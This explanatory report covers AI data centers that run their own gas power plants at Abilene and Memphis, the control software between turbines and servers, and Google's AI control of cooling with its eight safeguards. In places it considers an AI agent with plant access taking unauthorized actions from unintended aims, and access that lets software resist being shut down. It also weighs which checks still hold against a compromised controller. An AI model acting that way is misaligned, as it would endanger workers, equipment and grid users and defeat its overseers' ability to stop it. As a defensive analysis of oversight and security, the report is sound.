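# AI Systems with Access to Their Own Power Plants and Other Critical Infrastructure

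## How AI data centers get their power, and what a compromise could reach

An AI data center is a warehouse of servers that trains AI models or runs them for users. EnergyTech's *AI Data Centers Mark the End of Traditional Grid Assumptions* puts the expected demand of new training campuses at 1,000 to 7,000 megawatts each, compared with 50 to 100 for a large conventional data center. A large nuclear reactor produces roughly 1,000 megawatts.

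Most data centers buy electricity from the public grid and keep diesel generators for outages. But utilities now tell developers to expect a wait of three to five years for a connection, the trade magazine POWER reports, and a growing number of developers are building power plants beside their servers instead. These plants usually burn natural gas. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) counts 59 data centers with plans for on-site plants, totaling about 90 gigawatts. The industry calls this behind-the-meter generation, which COMPASS's *On-Site Power Generation Technologies Reshaping the Future of Data Centers* (2026) defines as generation that the customer owns, on the customer's side of the utility's meter. The ownership requirement is too narrow in practice, since some developers buy power from a separate company that owns and runs the plant.

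Sites differ in how they relate to the grid. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, separate those that can draw on plant and grid together, those that may only export their surplus, and those with no grid connection at all. A site of the last sort is an island. (Engineers also say "islanded" of a grid-connected site that has opened its breaker for a while.)

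All this puts turbines, valves and breakers close to some of the most heavily used computers in the world, and operators are starting to use AI software to help run the machinery. If an intruder, an employee or the model itself misused those computers, the harm would depend mostly on what connects them to the plant.

### From the pipeline to the server

Gas reaches the site by pipeline. Pipeline companies operate their valves and compressors through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems. A central control room requests readings from distant stations and sends them new settings.

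On the site, the gas drives a turbine or piston engine, which turns a generator. The control computer at this step, the plant controller, starts, stops and regulates these machines. In power stations it is usually a distributed control system, as the US standards agency NIST describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A supervising computer sends set points, which are targets such as a speed or temperature, to smaller controllers that each run one machine. Each smaller controller repeatedly reads a sensor, compares the reading with the set point, and adjusts a valve or switch to reduce the difference. A cycle can last from milliseconds to minutes. The turbine has one of these controllers for its fuel and speed, and the generator has one for its voltage.

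Islands with batteries need more layers than that. James Nyenhuis, who wrote the EnergyTech article and works for the control-system maker Emerson, lists very fast control inside the battery inverters, then control of the plant's electrical and support equipment, then power management, energy management and SCADA. He has a commercial interest in these systems, but his list is a fair guide to how much software an island runs on. Equipment from many vendors has to work as one system, so the upper layers can send commands to nearly all of it.

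Current from the generator passes through a breaker, a heavy switch that a protective relay opens when current, voltage or frequency leaves a set range. The relay has its own programming and can act without an order from the control room, though NIST notes that many relays also exchange data and commands with a control server. Short circuits can be harder for the relay to detect when the site runs as an island, disconnected from the grid. Holbrook and colleagues write that engines and turbines feed five to ten times their rated current into a short circuit, while batteries, solar panels and fuel cells feed in only about 1.2 to 2 times theirs, which may be too little for ordinary overcurrent protection to recognize. How well the protection works therefore depends partly on which machines are running.

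*Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the path. Cables carry the power through the building at roughly 11,000 to 15,000 volts. A transformer lowers it to around 400 volts, and a power supply in the server rack converts it to 54 volts of direct current. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with its own control electronics, often sits between the transformer and the rack. When the main supply fails, the UPS takes over within milliseconds and powers the computers until backup generators start. Very large data centers typically have one to two minutes of battery, and sites that serve banks have ten to fifteen. AI training centers mostly do without a UPS for the servers, because their software regularly saves a snapshot of the work and a power failure erases only the progress since the last one.

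The final control computer on the path runs the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to servers. The scheduler shapes the workload (the computing jobs running at a given moment), which determines how much power the site draws.

### Operational technology and its safeguards

Apart from the scheduler, the control computers along this path are operational technology (OT), meaning computers and networks that run physical equipment. Data centers also use OT for building automation, which runs the cooling, including its pumps and water supply, and often fire detection and suppression. Another system controls the doors, and NIST notes that the server holding the list of who may enter is sometimes in the cloud. In *Why data centres are reshaping resilience and cybersecurity for critical infrastructure*, Simonovich and Beato (2026) point out that the power plant, backup power, cooling and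 door access could each be misused in ways that disrupt the site or the grid, and they want operators to monitor them together. A failure in one soon causes problems in another. Servers overheat when the pumps stop, and repair crews cannot reach a pump behind a locked door.

Operational technology (OT) is harder to defend than office computing. Office computers last three to five years, while industrial control equipment lasts 10 to 15 and sometimes more than 20, by NIST's figures, so old systems often run software that the maker no longer supports. An office administrator can install a security patch overnight and restart the machine. At a plant, the vendor and the owner both have to test the patch, and the outage to install it may need days or weeks of planning. Some controllers have too little memory for encryption, and antivirus software may not exist for them. A mistake in OT can injure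 people and break machines rather than just lose or leak data, and NIST rules out any security measure that impairs safety.

On-site plants benefit somewhat from being new, since a controller that went into service in 2026 is not yet obsolete. But it will probably still be running in the late 2030s, after the company next door has replaced its servers two or three times.

Besides the controller, plants have a separate safety system that shuts a process down when it leaves safe limits, whatever the controller is doing. The safety system has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. Engineers traditionally kept the two systems unconnected. Some newer products combine them, occasionally in a single device, so that operators can see safety data on their ordinary screens. A combined product has to meet the same safety standard, but someone who controls one half may be able to get into the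 other.

### Three sources of compromise

A system is in a state of compromise when someone or something unauthorized can direct it.

The familiar attacker is an outsider who gets in over the internet, through a supplier or with a stolen password. Simonovich and Beato note that a data center cannot be entirely disconnected from outside networks, because some part of it must connect to them to serve customers.

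An insider already has access. Insiders can include the site's own staff, contractors, and technicians from every firm that supplied equipment. An island involves many firms, and the EnergyTech article lists developers, engineers, builders, and suppliers of controls, batteries and protection equipment.

Finally, the AI model could act on its own. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies at home and abroad, describes AI agents as software that can process data, make decisions and start actions autonomously. An agent with a login to plant systems would not have to break in to take a step its operators never authorized. It could do so through an error or because its training gave it unintended aims.

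The categories of intruder, insider and AI agent overlap. An outsider can plant text that a model then follows as an instruction (prompt injection), so the intruder acts through the model. A paying customer of a shared data center is also hard to classify, because they have an insider's access to the servers but are otherwise an outsider. The categories still matter for defense, because a better password policy helps against intruders but does little about a disgruntled engineer and nothing about an agent that someone has given a valid password.

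### Three routes from the computers to the plant

The most obvious way to disrupt a data center's power is to send a command over a network. An intruder who stole a turbine technician's remote-maintenance login could order a breaker to open, and the breaker would respond as it would to a real order. TechRadar's *A single cyber incident can lead to physical disruption* warns that flaws in a data center's power equipment could shut down entire computing networks, and that a breach of the cooling system may overheat the servers.

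The standard defense is to keep operational technology (OT) separate from other networks. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a guideline from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, calls for firm separation between a large customer's OT and its office networks, and for strict control of remote access. Texas RE, NERC's regional counterpart in Texas, states clearly that the advice is voluntary. Many companies divide their networks with a firewall, which is itself a computer that an intruder may take over. Physical separation is stricter because the OT shares no active equipment with any other network. Isolation is the staff's ability to disconnect a site's vital systems from all other networks and keep them running.

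Physical separation does not block the workload route, because the link there is the power cable. If a tenant's jobs in a shared data center all speed up and slow down together, the generators have to follow every swing, and the strain can damage a turbine. The tenant can cause this without sending any command to the plant, while using the servers in a way that the contract allows. *Bit2Watt* (2026) analyzes this kind of attacker, a customer with no privileged access. Earlier schemes for disturbing a grid through its customers were much harder to start, because the attacker first had to take over vast numbers of small devices such as air conditioners, as *Rented Oscillations* (2026) observes. In a data center, the attacker can rent a large load that is already in one place.

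Both of those works are researchers' analyses, not records of incidents. But there is physical evidence that ordinary computing can destabilize power equipment, even when the operator has no bad intent. Meier and colleagues describe a company that tested its own servers and found that its 40 UPS units began to oscillate at high load. The disturbance stayed inside the facility, and retuning the units' control circuits stopped it. In one instance, the trigger was the utility taking one of two transformers out of service, which made a previously harmless load a problem. On the wider grid, NERC warns of customers whose demand can change by hundreds of megawatts in seconds.

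The last route is through dependencies, which are anything a system needs from another system to run, restart or be stopped. If a plant's operators sign in with the same accounts they use for office email, an intruder who gains control of the account server can sign in as any of them, or delete the accounts and lock everyone out during an emergency. This can happen even if the turbine's own software is flawless and its network is well guarded. Dependencies can also be circular. Simonovich and Beato note that power companies use services in data centers for forecasting and dispatch, and those data centers need the power.

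Shutdown is the dependency people are most likely to overlook. If the only quick way to stop a group of servers is a software command that passes through them, stopping them depends on those servers handling the command correctly.

### Dual-use access

Export officials use "dual-use" for goods with both civilian and military applications. For a power plant, the term has a narrower meaning, which is that the access that lets software save fuel or keep running through a fault also lets it do damage or resist being stopped. A program that decides which engines run can cut the gas bill by switching off engines the site does not need, but the same permission lets it switch off engines the site does need. A program that moves the servers to batteries when the voltage dips will keep them running when lightning strikes a power line or when an official orders the supply cut.

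Some useful tasks don't need this kind of access. CISA's guidance gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that predicts an industrial generator's failure 30 days ahead. The system needs the generator's readings and maintenance records, but not the ability to start or stop it. The guidance recommends sending such data out of the operational technology (OT) network so that the AI has no standing connection into it. The dual-use problem begins when the software can send commands as well as read data, and some of the most attractive uses require this. For example, batteries that absorb swings in load have to respond faster than a person could approve each action.

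### Four questions for any site

Sites and incidents become easier to compare with the same four questions in hand.

An account of what a compromise could reach should name the equipment and the kind of access to it. Reading a turbine's temperature, changing its set point and disabling its relay are very different capabilities.

Lost computing time is expensive, but the loss ends when the power returns. A wrecked turbine could take years to replace, since POWER puts the usual delivery time at two to four years and EnergyTech at five to seven. A compromise could also injure people on the site and cause blackouts beyond it.

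A safeguard is most useful when it doesn't depend on the computer that has gone wrong. A spring-loaded relief valve and a safety system with its own sensors both work independently of the plant controller, but an alarm that appears only on the controller's screen does not.

A utility can cut off an ordinary data center by opening a breaker, but the batteries take over at once, and the diesel generators can then run for a day or more, up to 72 hours in some cases. An islanded data center has no grid connection, so there is no utility breaker to open. Someone on the site has to shut the plant down, or the gas supplier has to close a valve. Stored fuel could keep the plant running after the valve is closed, and Holbrook and colleagues mention liquefied gas as one such backup for when the pipeline fails.

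## On-site gas plants at Abilene and Memphis

Developers build their own power plants mainly to save time. In Virginia and elsewhere on PJM, a grid that covers much of the eastern United States, the wait for a connection can exceed five years, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-project tracker Cleanview. Elon Musk's AI company xAI had its first Memphis data center running four months after the first mobile generators arrived. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in early 2026, reports a matching 122 days in its stock-offering document, the *S-1/A* (2026), and 91 days for the first part of the next data center. It says a new 100-megawatt site usually takes about two years.

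The turbines cost little compared with the income lost to the delay. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing at the Memphis sites. In the first four months of 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy about $2.9 billion worth of turbines, which is less than three months of Anthropic's payments.

It is harder to say how much of this generation will be built. The 90 gigawatts of plans that Cleanview counts include many sites that will also use the grid. Axios reported in July 2026 that another firm, Occam Edge, tracks only 12 projects where on-site power is the primary supply, totaling about 10.6 gigawatts. Yet E&E News' *Texas approves data center behemoth's massive gas power play* reports that Texas regulators alone have approved more than 5 gigawatts of gas turbines for the developer Fermi America near Amarillo and 7.65 gigawatts for Pacifico Energy.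 Together, those two approvals exceed Occam Edge's total, so the counts evidently depend on how firm a project must be to be included. The energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that he expects much of the off-grid capacity will never be built.

### Abilene

Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency-mining company, is building a campus of about 1.2 gigawatts at Abilene in West Texas. Oracle leases it and runs the cloud service for OpenAI. The first 200 megawatts started up in September 2025. By December 2026 the servers had 824 megawatts of power capacity, according to *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер станет в два раза мощнее* (2026) on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

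The gas plant on the Abilene campus has a capacity of 360 megawatts. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* takes that figure from permit documents and reports that the plant was completed in January 2026, after 13 months of work. Five of the turbines are GE Vernova models derived from an aircraft engine, and the others are a Caterpillar model.

The Abilene campus is connected to the Texas grid, although Axios groups Crusoe with the developers of off-grid data centers. Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) states that the campus draws mainly on the grid and that the turbines will "ultimately" be backup for the server halls, in place of diesel generators. That wording allows for heavier use in the meantime. Cleanview thinks the turbines may first be the primary power source for training, which tolerates interruptions better than serving users does, and become backup as the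 grid connection grows.

The plant is too small to back up the whole site. It could carry at most 44% of the present server load, even if none of its power went to cooling, so in a grid failure Crusoe or its customers would have to choose which halls keep running. That may change, because Crusoe has applied to add generation at Abilene, according to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*. Crusoe has also ordered 29 of the GE Vernova turbines, nearly a gigawatt in total, but has not announced where they will all go.

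TCEQ's *Change of Name/Ownership* (2025), a form for transferring an air permit, names the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association as the plant's legal owner or operator from June 24, 2025. The responsible official on the form is the association's general counsel, who has a Crusoe email address. So the permit holder, the developer, the cloud operator and the user of the computers are four separate organizations, even if Crusoe people are involved in two of them. An engineer who sees a computing job disrupting a turbine would need to know whom to call at each.

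The association has also asked TCEQ for permission to run the five GE turbines on diesel for up to 200 hours in any 12 months. If the turbines could burn diesel and had enough of it in the tanks, closing the gas valve would no longer reliably stop them.

### Memphis and Southaven

xAI began at Memphis with a data center called Colossus 1, in a former Electrolux factory. It ran on mobile gas generators before the local utility could supply it in full, and aerial photographs showed as many as 35 turbines there at the peak. Grid power followed in steps, 150 megawatts in 2025 and then, by Cleanview's reading of satellite images, 300. The company removed most of the turbines as the substations came online. In May 2026 Cleanview counted 12, with about 198 megawatts of capacity, and 119 of Tesla's Megapack battery units, good for another 120 megawatts or so.

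Colossus 2 is much larger and relies less on the grid. The data center is in Memphis, but its power plant is about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of an old Duke Energy power station, and sends electricity across the state line by cable. Cleanview found no utility supply in May 2026. An estimated 59 turbines, some on trailers, provided about 1.3 gigawatts. When opponents asked a court to stop the turbines that month, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

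That arrangement ended on about November 30, 2026, when the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, connected Colossus 2 to its grid. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) notes that Musk put the new supply at almost a gigawatt, but TVA did not confirm the figure. ixbt.com estimated that the servers already had 1,246 megawatts of capacity, and Musk expects to double that within a month, so SpaceX will probably need both the plant and the grid.

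The battery installation has also grown. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports that a satellite image from July shows 720 Megapacks. SpaceX describes the installation as the first at gigawatt scale. These figures aren't enough to determine how long the batteries could power the servers, which depends on how much energy they store as well as how much power they can deliver.

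Ownership is more concentrated here than at Abilene. SpaceX states that it owns and operates both data centers. According to NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), from the civil rights group's lawsuit over the plant's air pollution, xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech owns the Southaven site, both companies operate the plant, and xAI's vice president of operations also signs regulatory papers for MZX Tech. These are one side's allegations, but they fit SpaceX's own account.

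Outside firms still have a stake in the machines. Cleanview names Solaris Energy Infrastructure as xAI's main turbine rental partner, with about 1,140 megawatts committed. On the *SEI Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, Solaris executives described a 15-year joint venture with their first big data center customer, whom they did not name. Solaris Energy Infrastructure (2026) reports that its partner in a venture called Stateline holds 49.9%. If that partner is xAI, as the turbine figures suggest, Solaris is the majority owner of some of the turbines xAI uses, and its technicians might well have access to them.

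According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), Anthropic uses all the computing capacity at Colossus 1. Anthropic's jobs therefore determine how much power the site draws, and another company's power equipment has to match that load. At Colossus 2, SpaceX trains its own Grok models and sells some of the computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

### Software between the turbines and the servers

A turbine and a computing job can affect each other through several layers of software. The layer closest to the turbine is the governor, a controller that adjusts the fuel to hold the shaft at its set speed. Any one governor has little influence on the frequency of a large grid, because thousands of generators hold it steady together. When a site runs as an island, disconnected from the grid, the frequency depends on the site's own generators. If the servers then draw more power, the shaft slows,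 the frequency falls, and the governor adds fuel.

The power demand of AI training can change faster than a turbine's governor can adjust the fuel supply. Data Center Frontier's *Power First* (2026) reports that Jim Summers, who heads the power developer GPC Infrastructure, told an industry panel in August that a training load may drop from hundreds of megawatts to zero within milliseconds. The turbine speeds up because it is still burning fuel for the lost load, and repeated swings can crack its parts. On the same panel, Shankar Achanta of FuelCell Energy recommended putting batteries or uninterruptible power supplies close to the servers to absorb the fastest changes, so that the generators handle only the slower ones.

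The plant controller, one level above the governors, divides the load among the turbines. A microgrid controller coordinates the plant with the batteries and the grid connection. It can open the breaker to the grid when the grid voltage is abnormal, and it chooses which parts of the site lose power when generation falls short. Energy management software plans over minutes to days which machines to run and when to charge the batteries, based on fuel prices, weather and expected demand. Vendors divide these tasks differently, and a single product may cover two of them.

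The job scheduler is the last possible link, and operators have a financial reason to connect it. Judith Judson of Calibrant Energy gave the panel the example of a 500-megawatt campus that can get only 300 megawatts from its utility. If the site can cut its draw to 300 megawatts when the grid is strained, it may run near 500 for much of the year. It can make that cut with batteries, generators, or software that pauses or slows computing jobs. S&P Global (2025) reported that Nvidia, the software company Emerald AI and three partners had announced a 96-megawatt data center in Virginia as a template for this kind of flexibility.

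The link between the energy software and the scheduler is more secure if information flows only to the scheduler. If the energy software only sends the scheduler a number, such as a limit of 300 megawatts, someone who takes over the scheduler can ignore the limit but can't send commands to the plant. If the scheduler can also request another turbine before a big job starts, the intruder can start and stop turbines with messages that look normal. A plant controller that checks each request against its own limits would contain much of the harm.

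Little of this software appears in the public documents on Abilene and Memphis, which come mostly from air regulators, courts and stock offerings, but they do describe some of the physical equipment. The NAACP's complaint describes at least ten transformers between the rows of turbines at Southaven and two white buildings that the plaintiffs believe are switch houses, which contain circuit breakers. Turbines of this type all need governors, and dozens of them feeding one load need a way to divide it among themselves, so each site almost certainly has a plant controller. Crusoe's plan to use its turbines as backup also requires a control system to start them and switch the data halls to turbine power when the grid fails.

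Microgrid controllers and energy management software are typical in the industry, so at least one of the two sites probably has them. Solaris bought a company that makes control equipment and sells that equipment along with its turbines, but this does not establish whose controls run at Southaven. No permit, filing or company statement cited here shows a link between the job scheduler and the power plant at either site. This is weak evidence that no link exists, since an air regulator has no reason to ask about one.

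### Who can cut the power, and what fails without the plant

Whoever runs the switchgear inside a data center can cut power to the servers however the site gets its electricity, provided the breakers still respond and the batteries downstream of them are also switched off. The supply arrangement affects what anyone else can do to cut the power.

Data centers ordinarily run on grid power with backup generators, so the utility can shut down the computers only if someone on site also keeps the generators from starting. If the backup plant is lost, the servers keep running until the next grid failure, then stop when the batteries run out. It is unclear whether the largest sites can have full backup at all. Summers asked the August panel whether a gigawatt of diesel generation for a gigawatt campus was logistically feasible, and left the question open.

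When a site runs on a grid connection and an on-site plant together, the utility and the plant's operator each control a share of the power. Neither can be sure of stopping all the computers alone, because the other source may keep some of them running. If the plant fails, its share of the load moves to the grid connection almost at once. Epoch AI estimates that the servers at Colossus 1 use 340 megawatts, and the grid supplies about 300. If the plant failed at full load, the site would have to draw on its batteries and cut at least 40 megawatts of computing, or more once cooling is included. If it reacted too slowly, protective relays might disconnect the whole site to save the equipment. This is a good safety reason to link the plant to the job scheduler, but that link would also be the most useful one for an intruder to find.

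When a data center isn't connected to the grid, the plant's operator or the gas supplier would normally have to be the one to stop the computers from outside the building. At Southaven before November, opening the breakers on the cables across the state line would also have worked, without relying on the turbines' controls. TVA's connection gave the utility some control over Colossus 2, but it also means that stopping the Southaven plant no longer cuts off the data center's power.

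If an island loses its whole plant, it loses its computers and their cooling, except for what the batteries and any spare generators can power. The effect of losing a single machine depends on its size. Summers compared a 300-megawatt turbine, whose failure could take out half a data center, with small engines whose failure nobody would notice. The 59 turbines at Southaven averaged about 22 megawatts, so losing one of average size would have removed less than 2% of the supply. xAI has also ordered five turbines of about 380 megawatts each, and losing one of those would remove as much power as losing about 17 of the smaller ones.

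Using many small machines protects a plant well against wear and chance faults, which usually disable one machine at a time, but less well against a compromise. If one plant controller runs 59 turbines, an intruder who controls it can stop all of them, and a fault in a shared gas line would do the same. Yuval Bachar of the data center company EdgeCloudLink described a design for smaller facilities that divides generation among isolated blocks to keep a failure within one block. That would also help against an intruder, but only if the blocks have separate controls as well as separate generators.

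### Setbacks in 2026

Several projects designed to run without the grid had problems during the year. In July, New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a 2.5-gigawatt Oracle campus that was to run on fuel cells. The decision could delay the project by years. A week later, the turbines at a much smaller off-grid data center in Virginia went down for 24 hours. The site switched to diesel generators on days when smoke from Canadian wildfires had already polluted the air, and residents complained of burning lungs.

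Axios, which reported both cases, adds that Abilene reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Abilene has a grid connection, so the outages are weaker evidence against off-grid sites than against the idea that a second power source guarantees reliability, since servers can't keep running without cooling even when they have power.

In March 2026 Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines for Southaven, totaling about 1.2 gigawatts, to replace the temporary ones. Deliveries of the permanent turbines are late, and the state let some of the temporary units run five months beyond their usual 12-month limit, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). By then the NAACP's lawsuit concerned 69 turbines, up from 27 in April.

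On October 30 the judge rejected xAI's argument that turbines on trailers are mobile and so need no permit. She had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for an order to stop them during the case (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). The federal government has sided with xAI, and the dispute over smog is now also about whether anyone may switch the data center's computers off. The Defense Department called the data center critical to national security (DiGangi, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, 2026), and on November 30 government lawyers asked to appeal the court's refusal to dismiss the case (Setty, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, 2026).

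## Google's AI control of data center cooling

Google has published far more about putting AI in charge of physical equipment than the developers at Abilene and Memphis have. The equipment cools Google's data centers and includes pumps, cooling towers and chillers (large refrigeration machines that cool water). In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built software that advised the equipment's operators. Two years later, a new version changed the settings itself.

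### From advice to direct control

Evans and Gao (2016) describe the advisory system in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. They trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, pump speeds and set points. Some networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could avoid recommending settings that would take the plant outside its limits. In a test at a working data center, the system cut cooling energy by 40% and the building's total non-computing energy use by 15%.

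At first, managers decided whether to act on each of the AI's recommendations, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The operators learned from the advice, such as to spread the cooling over more machines, but carrying it out took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. So Google dropped the approval step because it was tedious, and any plant whose software gives good advice every few minutes will probably face pressure to do the same.

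An advisory system changes nothing until a person acts, while under direct control the software's output reaches the equipment unless something stops it. The word "recommendation" does not reliably show which kind of system a product is. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes recommending set points to two commercial buildings, but once an operator had switched the AI on, the building's control system applied the recommendations automatically.

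### The control loop

The 2018 software ran in Google's cloud. Every five minutes it read the cooling system's sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software ruled out combinations that would break a safety limit or whose predicted effects were too uncertain, then chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. It sent those settings to the data center, where the local control system checked them against a separate set of limits and then applied them.

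Luo and colleagues, whose algorithm is similar to Google's, explain the choice in more detail. Their software controlled 12 settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps running. At each step it generated about 100,000 permitted combinations, and ten neural networks predicted the results of each one over the next 15 minutes. The software used the spread of the ten predictions to measure uncertainty. It added the standard deviation of the ten energy predictions to their average and usually chose the combination with the lowest total. Likewise, if a temperature reading had an upper limit, the predicted temperature plus the standard deviation of the predictions had to stay below that limit.

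Both systems only chose set points, and left the faster work to the ordinary controllers on each machine.

Direct AI control cut the energy Google used per unit of cooling by 12% at first and by about 30% after nine months, compared with past performance. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data. They also say that Google deliberately kept the AI to a narrow range of settings, which saved less energy, and planned to widen the range later. This restriction may be why the saving was below the 40% in the 2016 test, but that test used a different baseline, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how much the restriction reduced the saving.

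The commercial trials by Luo and colleagues saved 9% of energy at a university and 13% in a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and the existing rule-based controller ran the cooling plant on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies these trials as field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data center system as confirmed reinforcement learning (learning from the rewards that actions bring) because there is no public primary source.

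### Eight safeguards

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms that keep the cooling AI within bounds. They do not describe any test against an intruder, so the last column of the table is an inference from the design.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | If an intruder controls the cloud AI |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding actions with low confidence | Conditions the AI has little experience of | Fails, because the intruder can skip this step |
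| Checking each action twice, in the cloud and on site | A setting outside the operators' limits | The cloud check fails and the local check holds |
| Continuous monitoring for broken limits | A permitted action with an unexpected result | Holds if the monitor runs on site |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state | Harm that continues until someone notices | Holds if the trigger is on site |
| Smooth transfer during a switch | A sudden jump in the equipment's settings | Holds if the local system manages the transfer |
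| Constant communication between cloud and site | A lost connection or old readings | Little help, because the connection still works |
| Ordinary rules as a backup | Loss of the AI | Holds |
| Human override | Anything an operator notices in time | Holds if the operator sees true readings |

These measures back each other up well against an AI that is merely mistaken, but the confidence check is weaker than it looks. In Luo and colleagues' early versions, the networks often ignored the settings altogether and predicted energy use from conditions such as the weather. Their average error was still low, because the old controller had rarely changed the settings in the training data. Ten networks with the same flaw could agree closely and all be wrong. The researchers caught the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected.

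To collect useful data, they also relaxed the confidence rule in about one decision in 20. In those cases, their software favored promising actions whose predicted results were less certain. These experiments still had to stay within the limits.

Safety depends on how complete the limits are. Luo and colleagues used 59 limits on settings and 24 on sensor readings. Building managers could tell whether a situation broke a rule, but found it very hard to list all the rules in advance. Some limits contradicted each other and left the AI with no permitted action, so the team loosened them. Software can guarantee that it never requests a forbidden setting, but it can only predict the resulting temperature. Both the AI and the older controller sometimes broke the sensor limits.

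An incomplete list of limits matters more when the controller is compromised, because an intruder would look for the most harmful combination of commands that the limits allow, which a faulty AI is unlikely to find by chance. The limits also have to cover sequences of commands, since constant switching can wear out a machine even if each command is harmless on its own. One such rule in the commercial trials prevented chillers from turning on or off more than once every two hours.

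How independent two checks are also depends on who can change them and with which passwords. If the same administrator account can edit the limits both in the cloud and on site, an intruder who takes over that account can remove both sets.

The sensors are another shared weakness. In one of the commercial trials, water in the main supply pipe had an upper limit of 45°F, and the chiller's thermometer read two degrees higher than the pipe's. The AI learned to save energy by setting the chiller to 47°F, which brought the water to 45°F by the pipe's thermometer. But if the pipe's thermometer had been the faulty one, or if someone had tampered with it, the same behavior would have sent out water that was too warm while every check passed.

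An intruder who controls the local system would be much more dangerous than one who controls the cloud AI. The local system runs the last check and the backup rules, and the operator's command to leave AI mode probably passes through it too. The remaining protection would be equipment that the local system doesn't control, such as a server that turns itself off when it overheats.

Luo and colleagues' arrangement for switching the AI on and off is useful against a compromised AI as well as a faulty one. The ordinary controller ran the plant by default, and the AI's choices had no effect until the building operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the ordinary controller automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Google or its partner Trane, which supplied the building controls, could also turn the AI off by hand. After that, only Trane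 could turn it on again, so the AI couldn't restore its own control.

Google doesn't depend on the AI, because its cooling plant can also run without it, though with a higher electricity bill. However, the same cloud-based system directed cooling at several data centers, so an intruder who took it over might reach all of them at once. Only the local checks would then prevent problems at every site at the same time.

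### AI in power plants in 2026

Most of the AI that control-system makers now sell to power plants gives advice. In July, Emerson (2026) announced five AI agents for its Ovation control system. One can diagnose why a steam turbine's startup has stalled and suggest a fix, and another sorts alarms when hundreds arrive together. Emerson says operators always retain command. Honeywell's assistant for industrial plants uses language models to warn operators of trouble. In trials at Chevron and TotalEnergies, its warnings came 5 to 10 minutes before the usual alarms (Automation World, *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology*, 2026).

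AI already directly controls combustion in some gas turbines, though it adjusts only a few settings. A turbine has to limit both pollution and pressure waves in its combustion chamber, and reducing one often increases the other. In Power Progress' *Utilizing reinforcement learning tools for real-time optimization of aging gas turbines*, a Siemens Energy executive describes controllers that learned to manage this trade-off on five turbines at the Jebel Ali power station in Dubai. The usual learning methods would have needed about 100 years of operating data from a turbine, so the company developed a method that needs less. No sensor can withstand the heat at the turbine inlet, so a simulation estimates the temperature there. The company reports up to 3.5 megawatts more output from each turbine and up to 10% less nitrogen oxide, a pollutant.

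The Italian turbine maker Ansaldo Energia has a similar product, AutoTune, at more than 50 installations. It adjusts fuel flow and the exhaust-temperature set point, and can reduce the turbine's load. According to NS Energy's *Modernising 4000F and V94.3A Fleets for Renewables-Driven Flexibility*, one version uses machine learning to detect the first signs of combustion instability and act before it develops. Some installations may not have that version.

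Closed-loop control of a whole plant, in which software decides which machines run and carries out the decision, is less established. Siemens Energy comes closest to offering it. In POWER Magazine's *Energy Management Goes Beyond Monitoring to Decision-Making* (2026), one of its managers says that when a data center's power plant is interrupted, the system immediately makes a new plan for dividing the load among the machines. A colleague says the company can connect such decisions directly to plant control, and expects more autonomy in the next two to five years, with continued human oversight. Neither says whether a person approves each plan first. If the software acts alone, its access is dual-use, because the ability to stop a generator for legitimate reasons could also be used to cause harm.

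These are a vendor's descriptions of its own products. In Larson (2026), *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation*, Siemens Energy's Mark Robens argues that AI in power plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected operating data, an argument that suits a company selling control systems. Still, Siemens Energy's executives don't claim that plants already run themselves. In *No Boots on Deck?*, which describes the company's work on remotely operated oil and gas platforms, Koch, a vice president, calls full autonomy a long-term vision and wants human operators to keep final authority.

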